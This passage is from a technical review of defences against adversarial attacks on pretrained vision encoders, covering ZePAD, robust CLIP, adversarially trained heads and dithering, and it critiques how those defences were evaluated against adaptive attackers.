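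Musso and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2026 in undefended detectors of AI-generated images, which resisted an attack on the encoder's output much better than one that went through the next linear layer. A defence therefore needs testing with every loss an attacker could use. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest also hardening the encoder against attacks on each intended task. That may work, but the builder would have to know the tasks in advance, which makes a general-purpose encoder much less appealing.

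### Three encoders and a weighted vote

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, a more recent encoder defence designed to stop attacks made without knowledge of the task. ZePAD runs three encoders side by side, each with its own head. The defender fine-tunes two public encoders on attacked images and trains the third locally on clean images only.

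The system averages the three heads' probabilities, giving more weight to confident heads. If m_i is the highest probability from head i, its weight is proportional to

m_i · exp(3(m_i − 0.5))

A head with a top probability of 0.9 therefore counts about six times as much as one at 0.5. Lei and colleagues expect the third encoder's head to be the most confident on clean images and the other two heads to be more confident on attacked ones.

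ZePAD was tested on small convolutional encoders against AdvEncoder at 10/255. This attack looks for a single pattern that spoils many images. Across 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.4% to 78.3%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack rose from 13.1% to 87.0% and clean accuracy from 66.4% to 94.6%. The clean gain is weak evidence for the defence, because ZePAD includes an encoder trained on house numbers and the baseline does not.

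None of these tests used the task loss of the defended system. In the scenario Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows both public encoders but still looks for one pattern that works on many images. They don't report a per-image attack on the combined prediction, although the gradient of that prediction is easy to compute.

Part of the measured robustness also comes from using encoders that the attack did not target. In one test on animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.5% without the defence and 74.7% with it. Three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning reached 59.4%, so more than half of the gain came from adding encoders. An attacker who includes all three encoders in the loss would remove that advantage.

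Such an attacker could exploit the vote itself. Suppose the attack makes the third head give a wrong class a probability close to 1, while the two hardened heads still give the right class a probability of 0.6. The third head then gets 73% of the total weight, and the system returns the wrong class. White-box attacks often cause such confident mistakes. Belousov and colleagues show several examples in which an undefended DINOv2 classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 100%. I would therefore treat ZePAD as a defence against reused, general-purpose attack patterns, and its robustness to a task-specific attack as unknown.

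### Robust CLIP and the choice of pretraining

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues used the robust CLIP encoders described earlier as perceptual metrics, to judge which of two pictures is closer to a third. The encoders kept most of their accuracy on NIGHTS when the attack targeted this judgement. This is better evidence than a feature attack would have given. But the judgement depends directly on distances between features, which the training stabilises, so the result may not carry over to a trained head that depends on a few particular feature directions.

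Hardening CLIP can also make it perform worse on images that have not been attacked. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared robust and ordinary CLIP on classification, segmentation and visual question answering under difficult natural variation, and robust CLIP did worse in most cases. The images contain no optimised changes, so the comparison does not test whether hardening stops an attack.

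Some builders might hope to avoid this drawback by choosing an encoder that is naturally more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven undefended self-supervised encoders with an undefended encoder trained on labels, and concluded that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet. The most robust, MoCoV3, averaged 40.5% accuracy under attack, against 34.5% for the supervised encoder.

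Those averages cover 34 attacks of very different strength, only some of which use the task loss. An attack that changes a single pixel counts as much as PGD, though it left every model with at least 66%. PGD at the larger of the two max-norm budgets left no model with more than 1.5%. Even on the averages, three of the seven self-supervised encoders scored below the supervised one. The study gives little reason to choose an encoder for its security.

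The segmentation averages have the same problem. On Pascal VOC, the frozen backbones had an mIoU of 16.5 to 20.5 when averaged over seven attacks, but the weakest attack left about 70 to 77 and the strongest less than 0.1. Çağatan and colleagues infer from the similar averages that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation decoder rather than the backbone. The averages could equally be similar because all the backbones are so vulnerable that the strong attacks leave no difference to measure.

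### What training the head alone can do

If the encoder has to stay frozen, the defender can still train the head on attacked images. Rando and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a small DINO encoder and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. An ordinary linear head correctly classified 97.3% of the clean images. A linear head didn't generalise well under adversarial training, so they used a network with three hidden layers. Throughout training, they ran PGD against the latest version of the head, so the evaluation used the task loss of the defended system.

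The method worked at very small budgets but failed at larger ones. A simple example shows why. Suppose buses have the feature (1, 3) and trains (−1, −3), and an attacker can move the first coordinate by up to 4 and the second by up to 2. A head that adds the coordinates gives a bus a score of 4, which the attacker can lower to −2, so the head classifies it as a train. A head that uses only the second coordinate gives a bus at least 1 and a train at most −1, so it always classifies both correctly. Adversarial training can teach the head to ignore coordinates that are easy to move.

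If a larger budget also lets the attacker move the second coordinate by 4, a bus and a train can end up with the same feature. Any head, however it is trained, must then give both the same answer. Rando and colleagues' feature plots fit this account. At a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, the attacked images landed in a region where the head could no longer separate the classes. The strong feature attacks on DINOv2 suggest that its heads face the same limit at the usual budgets.

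Another version of the method scored far higher, but only on attacks made for other models, including the original one with its undefended head. Rando and colleagues trained the head on a mixture of clean images and images attacked in advance through a separate, fixed model. This head averaged 87.3% accuracy across several attacks and lowered clean accuracy by only about 4 points. On attacks made with a larger DINO encoder, it raised accuracy from 7.7% to 66%. These results show that old adversarial images become much less effective once the head changes, but they don't establish robustness to someone who attacks the new head.

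The same objection applies to their third defence, which uses a linear detector on the features to spot attacked images and sends them to a second head trained on such images. The detector works because ordinary attacks leave a recognisable trace in the features, but an attacker who knows about the detector can add its score to the task loss and suppress the trace.

Later work gives some evidence that heads differ in how much they amplify a disturbance. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much the logits changed direction relative to the features under the fast gradient sign method, and computed a similar ratio for the size of the change. For frozen encoders with linear heads, a regression on the two ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss. With only eight models, however, two unrelated predictors would explain about 29% on average. They also warn that attacks with many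 steps could behave differently, so the result supports further study of heads but is not yet a defence.

### Dithering the input

The remaining option is to change the image before it reaches the encoder, which lets the builder keep the published weights and existing heads. Belousov and colleagues tested Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a method from the 1970s for displaying pictures with few colours. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels that it hasn't reached yet.

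With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. Plain rounding turns a uniform area of value 50 black. Dithering sets about 39% of its pixels to 127.5 and the rest to 0, which keeps the average at 50. If an attacker raises the area to 53, the share rises to about 42%. Dithering therefore preserves a change in average brightness, but its dots obscure a fine pattern of small changes.

The dots can disrupt the encoder, so Belousov and colleagues also tried blurring the image after dithering. The table gives classification accuracy in percent on Pascal VOC with DINOv2 ViT-S and a budget of 3/255. In the PGD and SIA columns, the attacker ignores the defence. The last column gives the worst result for SIA when the attacker accounts for dithering.

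| Change to the input | Clean | PGD | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 | – |
| Denoising with a diffusion model, high noise | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| Blur | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Plain rounding, K = 3 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 65.7 | – |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Dithering, K = 3, and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
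| Dithering, K = 4 | 93.3 | 84.8 | 55.4 | 45.9 |
| Dithering, K = 8 | 93.7 | 56.5 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Fewer levels remove more of the attack but also more of the image. With two levels and no blur, clean accuracy was only 27.5%, while 20 levels removed almost none of the attack. Three levels followed by a blur lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and preserved most of the accuracy under all three attacks (88.1% under MI-FGSM).

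Blur provides nearly all the protection against PGD, reaching 88.6% alone, while dithering adds only 0.4 points. Against SIA, dithering adds about 10 points. For retrieval, adding dithering to blur doesn't help. Under SIA, mAP was 75.1 with blur alone and 71.7 with blur and three-level dithering.

### Why the attack must include the defence

Once a defender adds a transformation T, the system is g(f(T(x))), and the attacker's task loss should be

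L_c(g(f(T(x))); c_o)

An attack that leaves T out targets a different system. It can still succeed by luck or by transfer, but its failure proves little.

Belousov and colleagues included a horizontal flip among their baselines. Under PGD, retrieval mAP was 82.0 with the flip and 0.5 without it. However, an attacker can defeat this defence completely by flipping the photograph, attacking the flipped version and flipping the result back. The system's own flip then restores exactly the image that the attack produced.

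Dithering is harder to include because rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Belousov and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which rounds the image in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity function in the backward pass. In each run, the attack rounded the image to 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 levels, with either a 50% or a 100% chance of rounding at each step. They ran each attack with all ten combinations of these settings and reported the worst case. The next table shows these worst cases for three-level dithering with blur.

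| Task | Clean | SIA | Informed PGD | Informed MI-FGSM | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 90.8 | 79.6 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 77.3 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 72.1 | 64.6 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 63.2 |
| Depth, error in metres | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Retrieval, mAP | 77.1 | 71.7 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 70.8 |

Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective in the worst case. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that it resists these ten variants. Several of their results suggest that the informed attacks were weak:

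- Rounding at every step made SIA almost useless. Even the undefended model kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA.
- With a rounding probability of 50%, the attack did worst when it used three levels, the same number as the defence. It left 81.0% accuracy, more than the 79.6% left by SIA without any knowledge of the defence. The strongest variant used 12 levels, so a closer match to the defence made the attack weaker.
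- For 10-level dithering without blur, the supposed worst case was 3.7% accuracy, but ordinary SIA had already reached 2.1%. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so a true worst case can't be milder.
- Informed PGD was much weaker than informed SIA, as usually happens when the attacker's model differs from the target.

The attack as described also leaves out the blur, an important part of the best defence. The "informed" result for blur alone has the same problem, because that attack allows for rounding but not for blurring. A blur is a weighted average, so its exact gradient is easy to compute. With the settings used here, the blur shrinks a checkerboard of ±3 grey levels to less than 0.01 but leaves a shift of 3 levels across a whole area unchanged. An attack that included the blur would favour such smooth patterns.

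The same gradient could help against the combined defence. Because dithering preserves local averages, dithering followed by a blur produces nearly the same image as the blur alone. An attacker could run the complete defence in the forward pass and use the blur's gradient in the backward pass. This might not bring accuracy close to zero, because the blur leaves fewer effective patterns to choose from, but the defence would have to withstand this attack before anyone relied on it.

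The results on larger models need the same caution. Three-level dithering without blur kept a retrieval mAP of 88.9 on DINOv2 ViT-L under SIA, almost equal to the undefended clean score, but only against attackers who ignored the dithering. With PaliGemma, the same defence raised accuracy on "other" questions under SIA from 32.7% to 62.2%, but lowered it on clean images from 77.1% to 69.2%. This attack also ignored the dithering and used no task loss.
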